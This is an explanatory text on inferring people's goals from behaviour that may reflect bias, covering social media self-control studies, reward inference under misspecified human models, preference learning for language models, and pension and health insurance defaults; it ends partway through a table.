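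Demand for commitment is not always good evidence of temptation, though. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Temptation can hardly explain both choices. People who accepted contracts were also not much more likely to show signs of inconsistency, and making people more aware of the problem reduced demand for the contracts. Some participants may have accepted because they were confused or wanted to please the researchers.

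Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, rather than making a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. Those who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This makes confusion an unlikely explanation, but the limits may still have worked partly as reminders. The app warned people five minutes and one minute before their time ran out, which could help someone who had lost track of time but felt no temptation.

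The evidence suggests that many participants were present-biased and only partly aware of it. The control group, who had neither payments nor limits, underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps.

### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the participants' use of these apps. The experiment didn't measure this number directly. In their main model, it comes from three steps:

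1. In the first three weeks, access to limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model takes this as the direct effect of temptation.
2. Extra use today leads to more use later. From the way use recovered after the payments ended, the model implies that habit roughly doubles a lasting change in use, so 24.3 minutes becomes about 48.
3. Dividing 48 by the initial 153 minutes gives 31%.

The first step assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. If they removed only part of it, which seems likely because most people could override them, the true share is higher. If they also worked as reminders, or if people set them because the surveys encouraged it, the share is lower. Some people may also have switched to other devices. They reported using the same services for about 4 more minutes a day on those devices, though that estimate is uncertain.

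The second step matters just as much, because without the effect of habit the estimate would be 16%. This step assumes that habits fade at a constant rate and that time limits affect habits in the same way as payments do. If so, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits.

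The estimate also applies to a particular group, people who responded to a Facebook or Instagram advertisement early in the pandemic. Adjusting the sample to look more like American adults raises the estimate, as do most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried. It seems safe to say that self-control problems accounted for a substantial part of these people's use, but 31% is a rough estimate.

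Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (June 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also notes that the apps have changed since 2020, especially with the spread of short videos, and that the study included nobody under 18.

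### Three kinds of help

If giving in is a preference, a helper should serve the tastes that people's choices reveal. An app that recommends places to eat would send Alice to the nearest donut store, and a social media company would show people whatever keeps them watching. People can also use a product too much and still gain a lot from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users.

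If people are present-biased and know it, a helper can offer a commitment device. The app might show Beth the route without donuts, or let a user set a time limit. This leaves everyone else alone, including the 42% of participants who said they used their phones the right amount.

Commitment devices work less well for naive people, who may not ask for one or may choose the wrong one. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes could open a savings account and choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The accounts raised average savings considerably, but 55% of the clients broke their plans and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to keep them on track.

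Telling people about their weakness does not always help either. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate, a sophisticated person can do worse than a naive one, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway has less reason to hold out today.

A helper with more power can restrict the tempting option or make it more expensive for everyone. This also reaches people who don't know they need help. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a tax of $1.09 an hour would bring the participants' use down to what they would have chosen in advance. But people without a self-control problem would pay it too.

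In their policy paper, Allcott and colleagues favour help that people can adjust. Phones could prompt their owners to set limits, or come with limits they can change or turn off, just as some workplace pensions enrol people automatically but let them opt out. They are more doubtful about banning children from social media, because it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

They also suggest a way to decide which features of an app deserve restriction. Some features are simply enjoyable, and they make people want to spend more time on the app even when they choose in advance. Others keep people watching even though they would have chosen in advance to do without those features. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company or regulator can't tell them apart from usage data alone, but might be able to by asking users the day before.

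### Why should the earlier self decide?

All these estimates of overuse compare what people do with what they would have chosen in advance. But the person at the door of the donut store also has preferences, and they are the one who will eat the donuts or go without. Why should what they wanted when they set out for the cafe take priority?

Gruber and Köszegi use a person's long-run preferences as the standard because the person would apply them when voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise think the natural standard in most situations is how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. Neither argument is conclusive, because a vote about tomorrow doesn't count what the person will want when facing the temptation.

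A better argument is that the earlier self is usually less partial. Thirty days ahead, both payments are far away, so the person simply weighs an extra $10 against one more day's wait. On day 30, the $100 gets extra weight only because it is available now. The person would not give any other date this extra weight, and will not give it to day 30 once that day has passed. The wish for the $100 is also less stable, since in the table above the person prefers the $110 whenever the $100 is more than nine days away.

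This argument is about distance in time and doesn't show that earlier selves are wiser in general. Someone may plan to work every evening and then enjoy a long dinner with friends instead. If they didn't consider how good the dinner would be when they made the plan, their later self knew better. Allcott and colleagues raise a similar doubt about adolescents, who may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them.

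Sometimes policymakers can avoid choosing between a person's selves. Gruber and Köszegi argue that a small cigarette tax, with the revenue returned to smokers, benefits a smoker at every age. Each self loses almost nothing by giving up a cigarette that was barely worth smoking, and gains because the other selves smoke less too. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, in *Time Inconsistency and Welfare*, object that taxes alone help today's smoker but harm later selves, who have less need for self-control. They propose that people buy a licence when they start smoking, which commits their later selves to cigarette taxes with compensation. Gruber and Köszegi's claim covers only small taxes, so larger ones may still benefit one self at the expense of another.

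The later selves in the social media experiment modestly supported the limits. People with access to limits reported fewer signs of addiction and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use. Their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Most also kept their limits, but any change took effect the next day, so they were always deciding for a later self.

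The versions with a short delay give the later self more control. A person who reaches their limit on Instagram can ask for more time but has to wait two minutes for it. If the wish to continue is only a passing temptation, it should already be weaker when they are deciding whether to use the app two minutes from now. If they have a good reason to continue, such as a message from a friend who needs help, the wait does them little harm.

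## What happens when a helper picks the wrong explanation?

A helper can be wrong in two ways about why Alice eats donuts. If she gives in to temptation and the helper thinks she prefers donuts, it learns the wrong goal. If she does prefer donuts and the helper blames weak self-control, it dismisses a real goal as a mistake. Researchers have studied both errors, mostly by simulating people or assigning people tasks, because they then know the right answer.

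### Treating a bias as noise

Programs that infer goals still often treat mistakes as random noise, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does for people who demonstrate tasks to a robot. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the program sees more choices, but a bias causes errors in the same direction every time.

Suppose the train is better for the traveller, but an old timetable makes the bus look better than it is. A helper starts out thinking that either option is equally likely to be better by 1 unit, and assumes noisy choices with β = 1. Each bus trip then multiplies the helper's odds in favour of the bus by e, or about 2.7, and each train trip divides them by the same number. After seven bus trips and three train trips, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Watching the traveller has made the helper's belief less accurate, because the probability it gives to the train being better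 has fallen from 50% to 1.8%.

Chan and colleagues tested whether other biases have the same effect. They simulated people who each had one bias, which they created by changing one part of the Bellman equation:

| Part of the equation | Bias | How the simulated person differs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Noise | Sometimes takes a worse action |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
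| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| Rewards | Loss aversion | Gives losses more weight than gains |
| Adding up rewards | Focus on the peak | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Gives later rewards too little weight, or none |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future most steeply |

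Each bias had an adjustable strength. For the illusion of control, the person raises every probability to a power n and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With n = 2, an 80% chance of success looks like 94%.

The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. A program used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 reward functions a person had from up to 30 of their steps. When it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it did far worse than when it was given the person's actual bias, and in some cases worse than if it had kept its initial guess. The wrong assumption also led to much worse results in a simulated driving task.

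In one of their examples, a person stands on a grid with a large reward at the top and a small one at the bottom. The person looks only a few steps ahead, doesn't see the large reward, and walks to the small one. A noisy-rational person would probably take that route only if the small reward were worth nearly as much as the large one, so a program that assumes noisy rationality overestimates how much the person likes the small reward.

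Chan and colleagues used simulated people because an experimenter can't give a real person a single bias of a chosen strength. Real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has identified. The experimenter also couldn't check the program's answers, because finding out what a real person wants already requires assumptions about their biases. The simulations therefore show how much harm a wrong model can do if people have these biases, but not how often real people have them.

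### Does the helper need an exact model?

In many of the simulations, a program that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps and discounting the future too steeply, also did less harm than assuming noise.

A rough model of the traveller's mistake can be enough to identify the better option, but not always, as the timetable example shows. The traveller acts as if the bus were better by 1 unit, but the timetable accounts for 2 units in the bus's favour, so the train is actually better by 1 unit. A helper who thinks the timetable accounts for 1.5 units underestimates the train's advantage, at half a unit, but still picks the right option. A helper who thinks it accounts for only half a unit still concludes that the bus is better. For a simple choice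 between the two, any estimate above 1 unit is enough to identify the train as better.

A bias that the helper models correctly can even reveal more about a person's goals than perfect rationality would. A perfectly rational traveller always takes the train, whether it is better by 1 unit or by 3. A noisy traveller with β = 1 takes it on 73% of days in the first case and 95% in the second, so a helper who knows β can tell how strong the preference is. Optimism can also reveal preferences. On the grid, a sensible person avoids a nearby hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger one.

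In the random decision problems, given 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion made people's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did for at least one strength of the bias. But many strengths, especially extreme ones, made the goals harder to infer.

The driving task gave a similar result. A simulated driver behind a slower car could merge between two other cars or overtake by going off the road. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing evenly would give the right one a probability of 25%. The probabilities below are typical values, calculated from the average scores that Chan and colleagues report for a program that knew how far ahead the driver looked.

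| Steps the driver looks ahead | Probability given to the right reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the program learned almost nothing. The other two left the road if they cared enough about speed.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when they show a robot what they want. This would backfire if the robot didn't expect short-sightedness, and even a robot that did would need a precise model of it to benefit.

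### Options the person never considered

A helper can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice, even though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

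For example, suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer the cheap packet by 2 units or the flashy one by 2 units. After seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet once, it is 88% sure that they prefer it, and after three such purchases it is over 99% sure. If it knew that the shopper had seen only the flashy packet each time, it would stay at 50%, because the shopper would have bought that packet whichever one they preferred.

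Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error about people's options, using simulated people who showed a robot routes across a grid with lava on it. Some errors did no harm on average. If a person would choose the same route from their real options and from the options the robot assumes they had, the robot may learn too much or too little from the choice, depending on which rejected routes it assumes the person considered. Freedman and colleagues proved that the gains and losses balance exactly if the reverse error, with the real and assumed options swapped, is equally likely, though a particular error can still do harm.

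The largest losses came when the robot's options included the best route, the person's did not, and each set also had routes that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the person picks the best route they have, but the robot treats that route as the worst one available for their goal. The robot then learns close to the opposite of what the person wants.

Freedman and colleagues also gave a simulated person a plausible blind spot. The person was supposed to show the robot the best route, but assumed from the word "goal" that every route had to end at the goal square. The best route avoided the lava and never reached that square. The person didn't think of it, so they demonstrated a long route through lava, which made the robot's beliefs about what they wanted very inaccurate. A robot could avoid this error by asking, "Did you consider stopping here?"

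### Treating a real goal as irrationality

The opposite error can happen when a helper considers too few possible goals. Suppose it thinks travellers care only about speed, price and comfort, all of which favour the train, and it sees someone take the bus on 73% of days. Noise can't make the worse option the more frequent one, so the helper fits the data best by setting β to 0 and concludes that the traveller chooses at random. It may then book the train, although the traveller takes the bus for the view of the river.

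In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue instead that if a person looks irrational (has a low β) under every goal on the helper's list, their real goal is probably missing from it. The helper can therefore estimate β along with the goal and treat a low value as a sign that its own model may be wrong.

They applied this to a robot arm that carries a cup and that people can push to correct its path. In one example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot isn't programmed to consider that people may care about this distance, but it detects that the push also brought the cup closer to the table. An ordinary program would infer that she wants the cup near the table and keep it there for the rest of the task.

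Bobu and colleagues instead have the program ask how efficient the push was. It works out the gentlest push that would have changed the distance to the table by the same amount, and then estimates

β = k / [ 2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ]

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push, ‖u*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push with the same effect, and k is the number of joints in the arm, which was seven. Suppose the woman pushes with a strength of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, a push of 4.9 might have changed the distance to the table by the same amount, and β is about 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways, a push of 3 might have been enough, and β is only about 0.2. Someone who wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to waste so much effort, so she probably wanted something else.

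The lower the estimate, the less the program changes its view of what she wants. To set how strongly the program should react, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm for a given reason, such as tilting the cup upright. The estimates were higher on average when the reason was on the program's list than when it wasn't (p = 0.0017).

In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning. Each used both the new program and an ordinary one that treated every push as reliable. When the program's list lacked what the participants were trying to correct, the new program avoided learning something false and ended up with a path closer to the right one (p = 0.001), but it still hadn't learned what they wanted. When the list included it, the two programs did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new program, but they didn't rate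 it as better at understanding or completing the task.

### When the warning fails

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table. The robot's list contained three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop.

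| What people tried to do | On the list? | What the program inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with a fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, with a low β throughout |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a wish to avoid the laptop, with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

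The third row shows how a good fit can be misleading. Some routes that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so a goal on the list explained them well. Other people took routes that ignored the laptop, and the program's confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations. More varied demonstrations can therefore help, but a longer list of goals makes such coincidences more likely.

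In the fourth row, the goal was on the list and people still looked irrational. The program scored a route by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the best route went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made the movement smoother. They may have been demonstrating badly, or they may also have cared about smoothness.

The helper can therefore infer from a low β that its model of the person lacks something, but not whether the missing piece is a goal or a bias. In the bus example, a helper whose list of goals contains only reasons to take the train would infer a low β both for someone who likes the view and for someone with an old timetable. It would be right to suspect its list only in the first case. If the list included a liking for buses, the helper would get no warning in either case, because that goal fits both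 travellers well.

What the helper does after a warning matters too. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could stop and ask what the person meant, and that in other settings it could ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but it also treats a real wish as noise. The woman who wants the cup kept away from her would have to push the arm aside every time.

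### How large can the errors get?

No helper will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a small error in the model can lead to a large error about the person's goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however small the difference between the assumed and real behaviour, at least when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal.

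Their proof uses a hypothetical person with a very odd quirk. Suppose the helper sees someone press a pedal 41.37% of the way down. This person behaves almost exactly as the helper expects, except that if they have one unusual goal, they are far more likely to press the pedal by that amount. The quirk can be limited to such a narrow range of pedal positions around 41.37% that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But it changes the probability of the action the helper saw, so the helper infers a completely different goal when it should have inferred the unusual one.

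Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, since the quirk has to match the data exactly. They also give a condition that rules them out, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if a steady change in someone's goal makes an action less likely, further change in the same direction can't make it more likely again. A growing love of chocolate, for example, shouldn't first turn someone away from vanilla and then back towards it. Under this condition,

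average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average gap between real and assumed behaviour)

where the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. If the model of the person gets better, the largest possible error shrinks in proportion.

Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, even though it seems natural. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For example, if the helper has the person's discount factor slightly wrong, with two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula allows a gap in behaviour of up to 200. For comparison, the gap between taking the train on 73% of days and on 95% is about 0.26.

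Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Small gaps between modelled and actual behaviour led to small errors about the goal when simulated people had false beliefs, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The helper had to infer where the pad was. As its model of the players changed from near-perfect play to how they really played, its error shrank with no sudden jumps.

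That test was fairly easy, though, because the unknown goal was a single number and the "real" player was a program trained to imitate all ten people at once. The researchers also improved the helper's model by mixing in more and more of the right answer. Someone modeling human error doesn't have the right answer to mix in, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to offset it.

### Which errors can a helper afford?

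In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions still let a helper infer the right goal from unlimited data. They found that the answer depends on what the helper needs to know.

If the helper only needs to find the best course of action, the noisy-rationality model works for any behaviour in which the best action in each situation is also the most common one, whatever the exact percentages. The old timetable breaks this rule because it makes the worse option more common.

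If the helper needs to rank every course of action, its model can be wrong about β but nothing else. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 60% of days, the tram on 25% and the bus on 15%, but the bus would suit them better than the tram. A helper that assumes noise will correctly book the train, but when the trains aren't running, it will wrongly book the tram.

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. The scale would matter if the helper had to weigh this person's wishes against someone else's.

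A model that assumes perfect rationality is much more fragile and cannot accommodate any errors. This partly supports the widespread use of noisy rationality models, even though they describe many human mistakes poorly.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is safe if the helper is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or how the world responds to their actions. Errors about discounting matter because a reward function can contain hidden "deposits", which cancel out only if the helper has the discount factor right. Suppose the helper assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and infers a reward function with a deposit of 1,000 points. The person receives 990 points on arriving at a place and loses 1,000 one step later, which the helper counts as a loss of 990. If the real discount factor is 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, which leaves a reward of 10 points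 for visiting a place the person may not care about.

Even a small error in the discount factor can cause this problem if the deposit is large enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the possible damage on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause damage of at least 0.5, and so can any error about how the world works.

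Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, but they assume that the data point to a single reward function, which excludes hidden deposits. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers. If all the numbers are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are close together on that measure.

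Skalse and Abate's own measure has the reverse problem. It depends only on the order of preferences, so a reversal counts as a complete failure even when the person hardly cares. If a traveller prefers the bus by 0.01 units, a helper who books the train has the order backwards but leaves them only 0.01 units worse off. Their theorems also concern what could happen across all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some of these might avoid the problem. For example, a helper who knows that a commuter doesn't value passing through a particular station for its own sake can rule out a hidden deposit there, but the helper has to learn this from something other than the commuter's trips.

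### The noise assumption in language models

Developers often train language models on people's preferences by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. In the standard method, a second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisy-rationality formula for two options with β built into the scores. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that methods without a separate reward model make the same assumption about how people choose.

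A reward model trained this way can make both errors in this section. Suppose two answers are equally good, but hurried labellers pick the longer one 73% of the time because it looks more thorough. The formula gives the longer answer a 1-point advantage, just as it would if people really wanted longer answers. More labels from hurried people make the estimate more precise but don't correct it.

Suppose that 60% of labellers always prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 40% always prefer gentle feedback. The formula gives blunt feedback an advantage of about 0.4 points, the same as if every labeller slightly preferred blunt feedback but sometimes chose gentle feedback by mistake. A language model trained to get the highest score would be blunt with everybody, including the 40% whose preference the formula treated as random error.

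Training can also magnify small errors in the scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a flawed score as a mixture of two things:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that labellers happened to reward, and α is the share of the score that reflects what people want. Suppose α is one half and s measures how confident an answer sounds. These numbers are made up:

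| Answer | Acceptable to users (q) | Sounds confident (s) | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Confident | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A language model that gives each answer half the time satisfies 70% of users. If training pushes it to always give the higher-scoring answer, it satisfies only 60%. In the paper's own example, training also lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the score seemed to predict acceptability well in the training data.

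Labellers' choices also depend on what they think the program can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10 points, arriving by the safe road 6, and falling off the cliff −10. The cliff road is better only if the car has more than an 80% chance of staying on it. A labeller who assumes perfect driving will recommend the cliff road. But if the trained car stays on it only 70% of the time, the cliff road is worth 4 points on average, less than the 6 for the safe road.

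Someone who saw only the labels might think that this labeller enjoys cliffs, or that a more cautious one doesn't mind long journeys. Both may just want to arrive safely. In the experiment with Elfie the elf, people's beliefs about the ground could change their feedback. Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about a program's abilities can also change feedback, and that simple prompts could change those beliefs before people gave their preferences.

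Their proposed standard is that labellers should judge an action by how well the program will perform after training, instead of assuming that it will do everything perfectly from then on. In simulations, the trained program usually did best when the labellers' beliefs were closest to this standard. Developers could therefore tell labellers what the program is likely to get wrong. They would need to keep that information up to date, because if labellers expect the program to drive poorly, their labels will keep it on the long road even when it drives well.

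## When do the two explanations call for opposite help?

A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when the two explanations lead to opposite advice, and little harm when they lead to the same advice. In the bus and train example, booking the train helps a traveller with an old timetable but hurts one who likes the bus. Employers face a similar problem when they decide what happens to workers who never fill in a pension form.

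Many workers keep their employer's default pension contribution, the one that applies unless they choose another, so they act as if changing it were very burdensome. Some may really find the paperwork and the thinking unpleasant, in which case keeping the default is sensible. Others may never have thought about the form, and would lose almost nothing by filling it in.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, put both possibilities into one model. A worker gets some value from each contribution rate and acts as if opting out of the default had a cost c. The worker therefore opts out when

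value of the ideal rate − value of the default > c

What is good for the worker may be different. If the worker opts out, their welfare is

value of the ideal rate − f · c

where f is the fraction of the as-if cost that is real. It depends on why the worker stays with the default:

- Real hassle: the worker weighs up the effort correctly, so f = 1.
- Inattention: the worker never considers opting out, and doing so would have been painless, so f = 0.
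- Present bias: if the worker multiplies future benefits by ½, one hour of paperwork puts them off as much as two hours should, so f = ½. (This holds for a sophisticated worker. A naive one may put off the form forever, and f is then 0.)

The rule for opting out doesn't include f, so workers with the same c behave identically whatever f is. An economist can estimate c from their choices but needs other evidence to learn about f. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, point to the same ambiguity in why people keep an old health plan, don't claim benefits they're eligible for, or ignore taxes that aren't included in the price tag.

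### Five workers and two defaults

A made-up example shows why f matters. Five workers would ideally save 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their pay. Each percentage point away from a worker's ideal rate is a loss of 1 unit for that worker. Opting out gets the worker their ideal rate but acts like a loss of 3 units.

With a default of 6%, only the workers who want 2% and 10% opt out, because the default is more than 3 points from their ideal. With a default of 20%, everyone opts out. The table shows what each worker loses.

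| Ideal rate | 6% default, cost is real | 6% default, cost is not real | 20% default, cost is real | 20% default, cost is not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 15 | 0 |

The workers behave the same way whether or not the cost is real, but which default is better depends on the answer. If the cost is real, the sensible 6% default is better, because it loses 10 while the absurd 20% default loses 15. If the cost isn't real, the 20% default is better, because it pushes everyone into choosing the right rate and the push does them no harm. If only a fraction f of the cost is real, the 6% default loses 4 + 6f and the 20% default loses 15f, so the 20% default is better when f is below 4/9 and the 6% default is better when f is above it.

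But an absurd default is a dangerous way to make people choose. If the worker who wants 2% never opens letters from the employer, that worker would be stuck saving 20% and lose 18 units, compared with 4 under the 6% default. An employer could avoid this by requiring new employees to pick a rate before they start.

### Making opting out rare, or forcing a choice

Goldin and Reck prove that the reversal is general. If an employer can make everyone choose, doing so is the best policy when f is low enough for all workers and the worst when f is high enough. In the second case, workers who would have stayed with some other default had good reason to, and forcing them to choose harms them more than it helps them. The exception is a workforce in which everyone has the same ideal rate, because the employer can then make that rate the default and nobody has to do anything.

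When f is high, the best default is often the one that the fewest people leave. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this rule of thumb in 2003, and Goldin and Reck show that it holds if workers' ideal rates cluster symmetrically around a typical rate, saving too much is as bad as saving too little, and as-if costs are unrelated to ideal rates. The five workers don't meet these conditions because their ideal rates are evenly spread. With a default of 5%, only one of them would opt out (if indifferent workers stay), but if the costs are real, the workers would lose 11 units instead of 10.

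Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, found that when the costs of opting out are small, forcing a choice becomes better once workers exaggerate those costs more than threefold, which means that f is below one third.

The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose opting out really costs 3 units, ideal rates are spread evenly near the default, and the loss from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. Workers who judge the cost correctly stay with the default if they would lose at most 3 units by staying. Their losses range from 0 to 3 but average only 1, because small errors do little harm. They save 3 units of effort and lose 1 unit on average, so staying is good for them. Workers who exaggerate the cost threefold accept losses of up to 9 units. Their average loss is 3, which cancels out the effort they save. If they exaggerate more than that, they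 would on average be better off opting out.

The rule changes if many people have exactly the same ideal rate. Setting the default at that rate gives it to all of them without any effort, which is good however much they exaggerate the cost of opting out. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that in this case, when opt-out costs are small, the best policy always makes opting out rare.

### What the pension data suggest

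Goldin and Reck applied their model to new employees at an American firm that added 50 cents to every dollar they saved, up to 6% of their pay. They estimated an average as-if cost of $2,028 for an employee on the median salary of $40,000. But about 40% of employees had no as-if cost, and 10% had one of more than $6,000.

If the firm can only choose a default between 0% and 15%, the best choice is 6% whatever f is. Many employees want to save exactly 6% because the employer's contribution stops growing above that rate. An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov also found that the best default hardly depended on the explanation for people's behaviour.

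The explanation does matter if the firm can require employees to choose. Forcing a choice is better when f is below 0.08, and the 6% default is better when f is higher. Eight percent of the average as-if cost is $162. The median employee earns $19 an hour, so opting out would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much. Filling in the forms usually takes less than an hour, although finding out which rate to choose takes longer. If the whole process took two hours, employees would have to value their time at about $80 an hour for opting out to cost $162.

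Goldin and Reck therefore think that f is probably below 0.08 and that forcing a choice would be better at this firm. This seems plausible, but people may dislike an hour spent thinking about pensions much more than an hour at work, and a wage is a poor measure of that dislike. Goldin and Reck suggest looking at what people pay to avoid similar tasks, such as doing their taxes, though people could also be making mistakes in how much they pay.

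The 6% default is also safer than forcing a choice. At the median salary, it leaves employees about $160 to $200 worse off than if they all got their ideal rate for free, whatever the value of f. The loss from forcing a choice ranges from nothing to $1,760, depending on f. The default's loss varies little because f matters only for the people who opt out, and most of them have low as-if costs. Forcing a choice makes everyone bear whatever part of those costs is real, including the people who find choosing hardest.

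### When the workers' goal is wrong too

So far we have assumed that workers who opt out choose the rate that is best for them. If the objective they act on differs from their true objective, making them choose can only give them the rate they mistakenly want.

Suppose the five workers still choose 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, but each would be better off saving 3 percentage points more. Even if opting out is painless, the workers now lose 15 units in total under a 20% default, because they all opt out and save too little. Under an 11% default, they lose only 11. The worker who would have chosen 8% stays at 11%, their best rate, and the worker who would have chosen 10% also stays, ending up 2 points short instead of 3. The other three opt out and are no worse off than under the 20% default.

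A helper who thinks workers have the right goal but don't get round to acting on it should try to overcome their inertia, while one who thinks they have the wrong goal may want to rely on that inertia.

Goldin and Reck found that forcing a choice stops being the best policy for the firm once employees who choose actively save about 7% less than they should, a gap of only 0.6% of their salary. If they undersave by much more, the best default rises, eventually to the maximum of 15%. Researchers disagree about how much people undersave. Goldin and Reck cite some estimates that fewer than half of people save the right amount for retirement and others that more than 80% do.

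### Caution or confusion about health insurance?

A high as-if cost can reflect several things at once, and one way to separate them is to ask people. *Health Insurance for “Humans”* (Handel and Kolstad 2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015) did this at a firm with more than 50,000 employees. The firm offered two health plans with the same doctors and treatments. The generous plan covered everything from the start. The other had lower premiums, but a family had to pay its first $3,750 of medical bills and could pay up to $6,250 a year.

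Most employees chose the generous plan, including many who could have expected to save money with the cheaper one at little risk. An economist who sees only their choices and medical bills would conclude that they are very cautious.

Handel and Kolstad surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees and linked the answers to each person's records. About 20% wrongly believed that the generous plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Employees also said how many hours of paperwork they expected from the cheaper plan and how much they minded it. Economists call anything other than taste that affects a choice a choice friction.

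These answers predicted people's choices well. Employees who thought the generous plan had more doctors acted as if the cheaper plan were worth about $2,300 less to them than it was to employees who knew the truth. Those who strongly disliked paperwork acted as if each hour of it cost them $139.

Handel and Kolstad use a coin toss to show how this changes the estimate of people's caution. A person either wins $1,000 or loses some other amount, and the table gives the loss at which the average employee would be indifferent between playing and not playing. Someone with no aversion to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

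| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Choices and medical bills only | $367 |
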